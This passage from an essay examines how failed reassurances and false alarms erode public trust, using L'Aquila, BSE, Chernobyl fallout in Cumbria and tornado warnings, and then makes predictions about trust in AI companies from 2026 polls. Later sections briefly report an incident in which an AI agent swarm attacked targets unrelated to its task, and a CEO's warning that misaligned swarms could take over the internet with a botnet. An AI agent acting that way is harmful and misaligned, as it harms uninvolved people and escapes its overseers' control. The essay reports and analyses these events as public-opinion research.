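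The effect may also depend on what the audience already believes. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) hypothesized in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that people dislike hearing doubts about evidence they agree with. For example, someone who already thinks beef is safe may resent a scientist who says it is probably safe.

Speakers can also express doubt that the evidence does not support. In 2025 an American health agency changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism. The agency appeared to be admitting uncertainty. Psychologists led by the University of Vienna showed the new message to participants in an online study of 2,989 American adults. According to LISAvienna, an Austrian life science organisation, those who read it thought side effects more likely, were less willing to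 be vaccinated and trusted the agency less.

### "Unlikely" and "20 per cent"

*When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, reports three experiments that come closer than any others to comparing vague and precise claims that fail. In the first, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. An expert said that the lava was unlikely to flow as far as 3.5 kilometres, said that there was a 20 per cent likelihood it would, or gave both the word and the number. The lava then flowed further than that.

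The expert lost credibility in every version, most after saying "unlikely" and least after saying "20 per cent". Before the lava arrived, the wording made no consistent difference to credibility. In a second experiment, which involved 243 people and used a flood or a forest fire, "10–30 per cent" protected the expert's credibility as well as "20 per cent" did. In the third, with 246 people, a narrow range protected it no better than a wide one.

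"Unlikely" and "a 20 per cent chance" are supposed to mean the same thing, that the event happens one time in five. Jenkins and colleagues think that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening. In related studies, people saw how far past floods had gone and then completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance that no flood had ever reached. To these readers, "unlikely" meant something closer to "it won't happen". Boschi told the meeting at L'Aquila that an earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely, and a frightened listener could easily have taken the word the same way.

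In the first experiment, "unlikely (20% likelihood)" lost significantly more credibility than the number alone, which complicates the common advice to print a number next to the word. Putting the number before the word seemed to work better.

The expert's wording had no clear effect on whether people said they would evacuate the city the next time, or on how much they said they would pay for insurance after a flood or fire.

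These experiments covered only forecasts that turned out badly. Later experiments also included forecasts that came true, using about 860 people and an imaginary financial adviser. An adviser who called a rise in a share price "unlikely" again lost more credibility than one who gave a low percentage if the price rose. But if the price fell, the adviser who had said "unlikely" ended up with more credibility.

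This gives speakers a reason to prefer the word. In the larger of the two experiments, the adviser who said "unlikely" scored 0.80 lower (as d) than the one who said "25 per cent" when the forecast failed, and 0.46 higher when it held. If the forecast is a good one, it will fail a quarter of the time:

average advantage of "unlikely" = 0.75 × 0.46 − 0.25 × 0.80 ≈ +0.15

This calculation is rough because the two effects come from different groups of people. But most reassurances prove right, so an official who cares about reputation may do better on average with a word that sounds firm. The rare failure then does more harm, usually to other people.

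### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Participants in these experiments learned about a mistake within minutes and lost nothing because of it. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied people who lived with the consequences of a mistake for years.

In early May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Ministers said the fallout posed no risk to health in Britain. On 20 June the government banned farmers in parts of Cumbria from moving their sheep or sending them for slaughter. Its scientists expected the ban to last only about three weeks because they thought caesium levels in the sheep would fall quickly. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and on some farms restrictions remained until 2012.

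The scientists had relied on what they knew about lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, grass keeps absorbing caesium, which sheep then take in when they graze.

Unlike "beef is safe", the claim that the ban would last three weeks said exactly what would count as its failure. Farmers could check it against a calendar. That did not save the scientists' reputation, but from Wynne's interviews it seems that the farmers resented several things more than the wrong number:

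- The scientists had sounded certain, and went on sounding certain when they revised their advice.
- They did not ask farmers, who knew the hills and the animals. In one trial, officials fenced sheep into small plots to compare treatments of the soil. Farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when penned in, and the officials later quietly abandoned the trial.
- They suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner valley pastures for longer, which would have used up grass the farms needed for later in the year.

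Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957 and officials had said little about the fallout. Scientists insisted they could tell Chernobyl caesium from older contamination. Later measurements suggested that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from weapons tests, the 1957 fire and other sources. This looked like confirmation to the farmers who had suspected Sellafield.

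Wynne concluded that the farmers judged the experts by how they behaved, including whether they could admit a mistake, as well as by what they said. His evidence is limited because he talked to people who had lost money, after the event, and had no measure of how much they had trusted scientists before it. The farmers also had to keep cooperating with the officials they distrusted, because they could not sell a sheep until someone had measured its radioactivity.

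### What the polls show

If a failed reassurance destroyed trust in scientists generally, British polls should show it after 1996. The pollster Ipsos has asked Britons since 1983 whether they trust people in various jobs to tell the truth, but it added scientists only in 1997.

| Year | Trust scientists to tell the truth | Trust government ministers to tell the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Not asked | 16% |
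| 1993 | Not asked | 11% |
| 1997 | 63% | 12% |
| 1999 | 63% | 23% |
| 2018 | 85% | 22% |

Only about one person in nine trusted ministers in 1993, three years before the announcement about BSE, so ministers had little trust to lose. The figure nearly doubled between 1997 and 1999, after a change of government. Trust in scientists may have dropped in 1996, but this series has no earlier figure for comparison. If it did drop, it more than recovered over the next two decades.

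In 2000 a House of Lords committee described a "crisis of trust" in science. It found that people were most suspicious of science connected with government or industry. Trust in government and industry scientists could therefore decline while polls still showed that people considered scientists in general truthful.

*Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* uses the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys to examine British trust in the people who manage the risks of biotechnology. That trust fell between 1996 and 1999, during a run of bad news about biotechnology, then rose sharply between 1999 and 2002. If trust were as hard to rebuild as the asymmetry principle implies, it should not have recovered within three years.

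The new Food Standards Agency opened in the middle of that recovery, though the survey cannot show that the agency caused it. The agency has kept a good reputation since. In its own 2020 survey, around three quarters of those who knew something about it said they trusted it to do its job. Replacing the institution that gave the failed reassurance may be one way to regain trust, because the new one starts without the old one's record.

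Researchers do not appear to have published any survey series in which people in Italy were asked the same question about seismologists or the Civil Protection Department before and after the L'Aquila earthquake. The testimony that Ciccozzi analysed for the trial shows that bereaved relatives felt deceived, but it provides little evidence of how Italians elsewhere felt.

### Distrust that spreads, and people who comply anyway

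General polls can miss a loss of trust that spreads from one topic to others in the same field. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said the way scientists and politicians had talked about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of these people blamed communication they could not understand, and about 61 per cent said important information had been missing, such as information about harms and uncertainty.

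This suggests that distrust can spread from one vaccine to others, which may have been tested for decades. But the survey included only people who were already hesitant, and it asked them to explain why they had changed their minds. Someone who came to dislike vaccines for other reasons may blame official communication because that sounds more respectable.

People can also distrust experts and still follow their advice. *Decisions about adopting novel COVID‐19 vaccines among White adults* reports interviews with vaccinated and unvaccinated people in a rural American state. Both groups complained that the experts had reversed their advice about masks. One vaccinated man said that hearing first that masks don't work and then that they do "was a problem for me". A woman who had refused the vaccine said much the same about the experts' "flip-flop".

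The market for beef shows that behaviour can be a poor guide to trust. Sales in Britain fell by about 40 per cent almost immediately after the announcement of March 1996, but by 2000 households were eating roughly as much beef as in 1995. Lower prices and stricter rules, including a ban on meat from most cattle over 30 months old, gave people reasons to buy beef again without having to believe a minister. The recovery in sales therefore did not show that trust had recovered, and polls about ministers showed little sign of the crisis.

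### When the alarm is false

Officials who worry about giving false comfort can instead warn too often. In January 2013, three months after the convictions at L'Aquila, Italian authorities warned that more shocks might hit Garfagnana, a mountainous area of Tuscany. Thousands of people spent the night outside their homes, and no large earthquake followed.

The best evidence on repeated false alarms comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are not followed by a tornado in the area warned. In a 2009 paper, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates. After adjusting for factors such as the tornado's strength and the time of day, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the local false-alarm rate raised the expected number of deaths from a tornado by 12 to 29 per cent. This suggests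 that false alarms affect how people act, though the study can't show what the victims were thinking.

Survey results are less consistent. In 2015 the political scientist Joseph Ripberger and his colleagues found that people who thought their local tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust. But four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, published in 2019, found no link between a county's actual false alarm rate and whether people took shelter. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate.

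Giving a probability seems to reduce the loss of trust after false alarms, as it does after failed reassurances. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to play the manager of a road crew who must decide each night whether to pay for salting the roads. Players followed the advice somewhat less when it had often proved unnecessary. Those who also saw the probability of freezing trusted the forecast more and made better decisions. If a warning gives a 30 per cent chance of freezing and the night stays mild, the warning has not obviously failed, and the manager can still see why it was worth giving.

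### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares an undefined reassurance with a checkable one when both fail. Batteux and colleagues varied how sure the speaker sounded. Jenkins and colleagues came closer with "unlikely", but that word at least refers to a probability, and "safe" may not. The lava in their story clearly passed the line, so the expert could not argue that the forecast had been correct.

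When a reassurance uses an undefined term, the speaker's first response is often to argue that it wasn't wrong, as the EPA did about the air in New York. Some listeners will accept this defence and never conclude that the reassurance failed. Others will feel tricked, and may then distrust the speaker more than they would someone who got a number wrong. These reactions have opposite effects on average trust, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

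The experiments are also too short. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* calls for research on long-term as well as immediate responses to uncertainty. A participant who learns on the next screen that a statement was wrong still remembers its exact wording. British shoppers heard reassurances about beef for most of the decade before March 1996, and by then many probably remembered little beyond the word "safe".

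## What does this predict for trust in AI researchers and companies?

Few Americans trust the people who tell them that AI is safe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 3 per cent of adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21 per cent had some, 29 per cent had "not so much" and 45 per cent had none. British ministers were no more trusted before the crisis over BSE in beef.

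A company whose reassurance fails therefore has little trust left to lose. AI scientists have more.

### Where trust stands in 2026

Answers to survey questions depend on the wording, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys, all of which drew their respondents at random. Polls that anyone can join are much less reliable. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but Pew Research Center found 3 per cent when it asked a random sample the same question.

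All five surveys found more people negative about AI than positive. They include a Pew survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (2026). The table adds Quinnipiac's September poll, which is newer than the one in Roser's chart.

| Survey | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 3,488 adults, 22–28 June 2026 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% in between |
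| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 adults, 16 June–19 July 2026 | Over the next 10 years, will AI's impact on the US be positive or negative? | 39% negative, 18% positive, 35% equal |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 53% harm, 34% good |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 2,545 adults, 9–13 October 2026 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

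Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. Gallup's May survey of 3,270 adults included a middle answer, and only 9 per cent chose the positive one. In Pew's surveys, concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026.

These questions are about the technology. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked about the scientists. In February 2025, 1,716 American adults rated AI scientists and scientists in general on 13 qualities, from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. An earlier survey had asked the same about climate scientists. These are five of the 13:

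| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Take responsibility | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |

AI scientists did worst on unintended consequences, but they did almost as well as other scientists on catching mistakes and taking responsibility. Their overall ratings had not changed significantly since February 2024. Politics mattered less than in other fields. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher.

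Americans don't have much faith in the government on AI either. When ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos asked which party people trusted to handle AI, 49 per cent said neither, more than on any of the other 12 issues in the poll. AP-NORC (2026) found that 44 per cent of adults trust information from federal agencies at least a moderate amount. Between 2024 and 2026 that share rose from 26 to 49 per cent among Republicans and fell from 72 to 41 per cent among Democrats. A federal agency that called AI safe would probably reassure mainly the president's supporters. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans most trust independent experts, from outside both government and the industry, to regulate AI.

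### Did the incidents of 2026 change opinion?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished its survey interviews two days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. Opinions had hardly changed since the spring, when 42 per cent expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. The centre interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, so interviewing them again would be the best way to see how the incidents affected opinion.

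In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53 per cent in September. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the March figure had already risen 11 points since April 2025.

Another poll found that opinion of AI had improved. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51 per cent unfavourably in September, compared with 46 and 45 per cent by the first days of October. A one-month change in a single poll is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with a collapse.

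The incidents may have affected which dangers people worry about. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported in October that 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65 per cent for the loss of many jobs and 33 per cent for human extinction. Without an earlier figure, it is unclear whether the summer's news increased concern about hacking. Even in September, more people told Quinnipiac they worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 per cent).

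So Americans did not turn sharply against AI after the incidents. They may still have lost trust in the companies, since people can like a product and distrust its maker. The 24 per cent who trusted AI leaders in September is a single reading, so it can't show whether trust fell.

Opinion on AI can move fast. The share of respondents who opposed new data centres in their own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the spring and summer rounds of the Annenberg survey.

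### How AI differs from beef and earthquakes

British officials presented a fairly united view of beef, and nobody on the L'Aquila commission publicly contradicted De Bernardinis, but AI experts disagree openly. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a tool humans can control and the other that it is an agent they may not be able to control. Overall, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

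When asked whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", safety researchers averaged 1.29 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, while other academics averaged 2.93. These numbers are rough, because only about ten safety researchers took part and nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not answer. But anyone who hears a reassurance about AI can easily find an expert who rejects it. This probably makes people less reassured at first, and less shocked if the reassurance turns out to be wrong.

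Experts also judge AI's risks and benefits differently from the public. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to judge short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good overall. An expert who calls the risks of AI acceptable may therefore be sincere and well informed but still use a standard that most listeners would reject. Calman's definition of "safe" as free from unacceptable risk had the same problem.

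OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models they describe as aligned or low-risk, so listeners have an obvious reason to discount what they say. Listeners had no such reason to discount a chief medical officer, and even the agriculture ministry, which wanted farmers to prosper, did not sell beef.

People also have direct experience of AI. In the Annenberg survey, 34 per cent had used it many times or almost every day in the past month. People who use a chatbot can see for themselves when it makes things up, whereas nobody could learn about BSE by eating a burger. But they learn little about what an AI agent might do inside a company's test environment, where most of the serious incidents happened.

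### The same leaders also warn

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", though they need not stop training them. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the Hugging Face intrusion, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with its task. Amodei thought a more capable swarm with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage.

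His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because companies can't legally coordinate on everything.
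3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He thought the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

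In the same month, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its new model, Mythos 5.1, as "low". The two statements are consistent, because the rating covers one existing model and the essay is mostly about future ones, but a customer may still wonder whether to feel reassured. The beef case was different, because no British minister called for the country to produce less beef while saying that it was safe.

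Warnings like Amodei's might protect trust, as advance notice did when pandemic guidance changed. People who have heard a chief executive say that things could go badly wrong may blame the company less if they do. This is an inference from the pandemic case, and the company's rivals could just as well quote the warning as an admission of fault.

### Four predictions

The predictions below are inferences from the earlier cases and from experiments on trust. Nobody designed the polls of 2026 to test them.

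#### Another incident will not cause a sharp fall in trust in company leaders

If another incident like the one at Hugging Face occurs, the share of Americans with at least some trust in AI company leaders should fall by less than ten percentage points. That share is now 24 per cent, so a ten-point fall would require about two in five of those people to change their minds. In Poortinga and Pidgeon's study of genetically modified food, bad news outweighed good news most clearly among people with moderate views. Half of the Americans in Quinnipiac's poll have "some" or "not so much" trust, so the main change may be a rise in the share who have none, from 45 per cent.

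A pollster could refute this prediction by asking Quinnipiac's question shortly before and after an incident and finding a drop of ten points or more. The steady answers about harm only weakly support the prediction because they concern AI in general.

#### Unqualified claims will cost more trust than qualified ones

If GPT-6 Astra causes serious harm, people who read OpenAI's description of it as the best-aligned model in the world should lose more trust in the company than people who read a cautious description that mentioned that it is hard to monitor. Batteux and colleagues found a difference of this kind for statements about vaccines, and Jenkins and colleagues found one for statements about lava.

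A researcher could randomly assign participants to read one of the two descriptions, then give everyone the same news of an incident. If trust fell as much after the cautious description as after the other, the prediction would be wrong. About 270 participants would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Batteux and colleagues found. The effect may well be smaller for AI companies, because their readers start out more sceptical. Detecting an effect half as large would require about four times as many participants.

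The 2026 polls can't help here. They did not ask what respondents had read or heard about particular models.

#### Companies will take the blame before university researchers do

After BSE, the British were most suspicious of science tied to government or industry. Americans prefer independent experts as regulators of AI, which suggests a similar suspicion. So trust in university AI researchers should fall less after an incident than trust in company researchers. Surveys of trust in each group before and after an incident could test this.

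The results in Walter and colleagues' study don't separate academic AI researchers from those at companies, and in practice the two groups are hard to separate. Gioino described a paper, published on 28 September, which warned that AI could soon speed up its own development. Its authors included the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders. If people hear about "AI scientists" as a single group, academics may lose trust because of something a company did. That trust also has room to fall, since a trustworthiness score of 2.97 is almost exactly in the middle of the scale.

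The survey is large enough that, if Walter and colleagues repeat it, they could detect a change of about 0.1 in that score. A clear drop since 2025 would suggest that lost trust spreads within the field. It looks less likely to spread to science in general. Americans already rated AI scientists much lower than other scientists in 2024, and a year later the trustworthiness score for scientists in general had fallen only from 3.60 to 3.56.

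#### Denying the error will look evasive

After an incident, a company that has called its model "aligned" can say that the word never covered what happened, as the EPA did about "safe" air. The claim then cannot be formally refuted, but this defense should hurt the company's reputation for honesty more than its reputation for skill.

Americans already distinguish between AI scientists' competence and their trustworthiness. They rated AI scientists 0.68 points lower for trustworthiness than for competence, about twice the gap for scientists in general. They rated AI scientists nearly the same as scientists in general on taking responsibility, so AI scientists could still lose their reputation for it.

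A researcher could test this prediction by showing people a fictional company that responds to an incident either by admitting that its claim was wrong or by explaining that the claim did not apply. If the explanation preserved as much trust as the admission, vague language would be safer for companies than this argument implies. This is quite possible, because some people will accept the explanation. No 2026 poll measured reactions to the companies' explanations.

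### If people already discount what companies say

Some people would expect failed reassurances to have no effect. If 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in AI leaders, a company's claim that its model is safe never reassured most Americans, and they learn nothing new when the claim fails. Shoppers, similarly, don't feel betrayed when a washing powder falls short of its advertising. On this view, the experiments are misleading because they used health authorities and neutral experts, whom participants had some reason to believe.

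The flat polls fit this forecast at least as well as they fit the first prediction above. The two differ about the 24 per cent who do trust AI leaders, roughly 60 million adults. After an incident, this group should shrink if trust is merely low, but its views should not change if people discount company claims completely. Only a survey that returns to the same people can distinguish these outcomes, because polling new people each time can't show who has changed.

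People who discount a company's claims still have to decide whether to use its product, and may look for reassurance elsewhere. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent of respondents wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. If people come to rely on independent assessors instead, a false reassurance from an assessor could do more damage than one from a company, because people would believe it.

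### If usefulness outweighs failure

Slovic thought trust was hard to build partly because nobody notices a day without an accident. AI may be an exception, because users see a chatbot succeed every time it explains a medical letter or fixes a spreadsheet. A person who gets help 20 times a week may care little about an intrusion at a company they have never heard of. Even people who give up a product after a scare may return to it, as British households did with beef within a few years of the BSE crisis.

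AP-NORC found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6 to 11 per cent between 2024 and 2026. In the October poll, 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally, but only 42 per cent said it was good for society. The Annenberg survey found that heavy users viewed AI much more favourably than people who had not used it in the past month. Among heavy users, 29 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 29 per cent a negative one. Among those who had not used it in the past month, 9 per cent expected a positive effect and 54 per cent a negative one.

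But people who like AI are also more likely to use it, so the link does not show that use improves opinion. Use and opinion have not moved together over time. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that use had increased while opinion had worsened. Between the spring and summer Annenberg surveys, the share using AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent, while opinion stayed about the same. School holidays can't fully explain that fall, because it also occurred among people over 65.

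Finding AI useful does not seem to make people trust the companies to regulate themselves either. Among heavy users, 63 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 68 per cent of all adults. After a failed reassurance, people will most likely keep using AI and keep distrusting its makers, much as farmers in Cumbria went on dealing with officials they distrusted. It would count against this forecast if a survey of the same people over time showed that those who took up AI came to trust company leaders more, even after an incident.

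### If the alarm proves false

A warning that proves wrong may damage trust in the person who gave it as much as a failed reassurance would. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027) a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If nothing like this happens, critics can quote the essay for years. President Trump had already called warnings about AI a "hoax". Amodei wrote that his company's earlier warnings had brought accusations of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own interest, and a false alarm would seem to confirm them.

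Amodei could defend a failed warning by pointing to its wording, much as companies can when a reassurance fails. He said that a swarm "could be capable" of this, and only if it was as badly misaligned as the one at Hugging Face. If September 2027 passes without the harm he described, he can say that the ability existed but no swarm used it, or that companies slowed down in time. Researchers could test the claim about ability by turning off the strongest agents' safeguards and letting them attack a large simulated network. It would be harder to test whether the warning had prevented the harm.

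Few people will remember these conditions, because warnings lose their qualifications on the way to the public, just as reassurances do. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, summarized the warning as agent swarms that could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now". The article gave only the earliest date in the range and left out the condition about misalignment.

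A false alarm would probably damage trust less than a false reassurance, at least at first. Most Americans already agree with people who warn about AI. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Bull (2026) reported that 64 per cent hold this view. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47 per cent wanted American companies to slow down, and another 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. People with firm opinions tend to explain away news that contradicts them, so a year without the predicted harm may change few minds. Research on false tornado warnings also gives mixed results.

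Party politics could change this. Liberals and conservatives viewed AI scientists similarly in early 2025, but by October 2026, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. If the gap widens, Amodei may lose a great deal of trust among Republicans and hardly any among Democrats if he misses a deadline. To test this, pollsters would need to ask about trust in the people who warn about AI separately from trust in the companies, now and again after September 2027.
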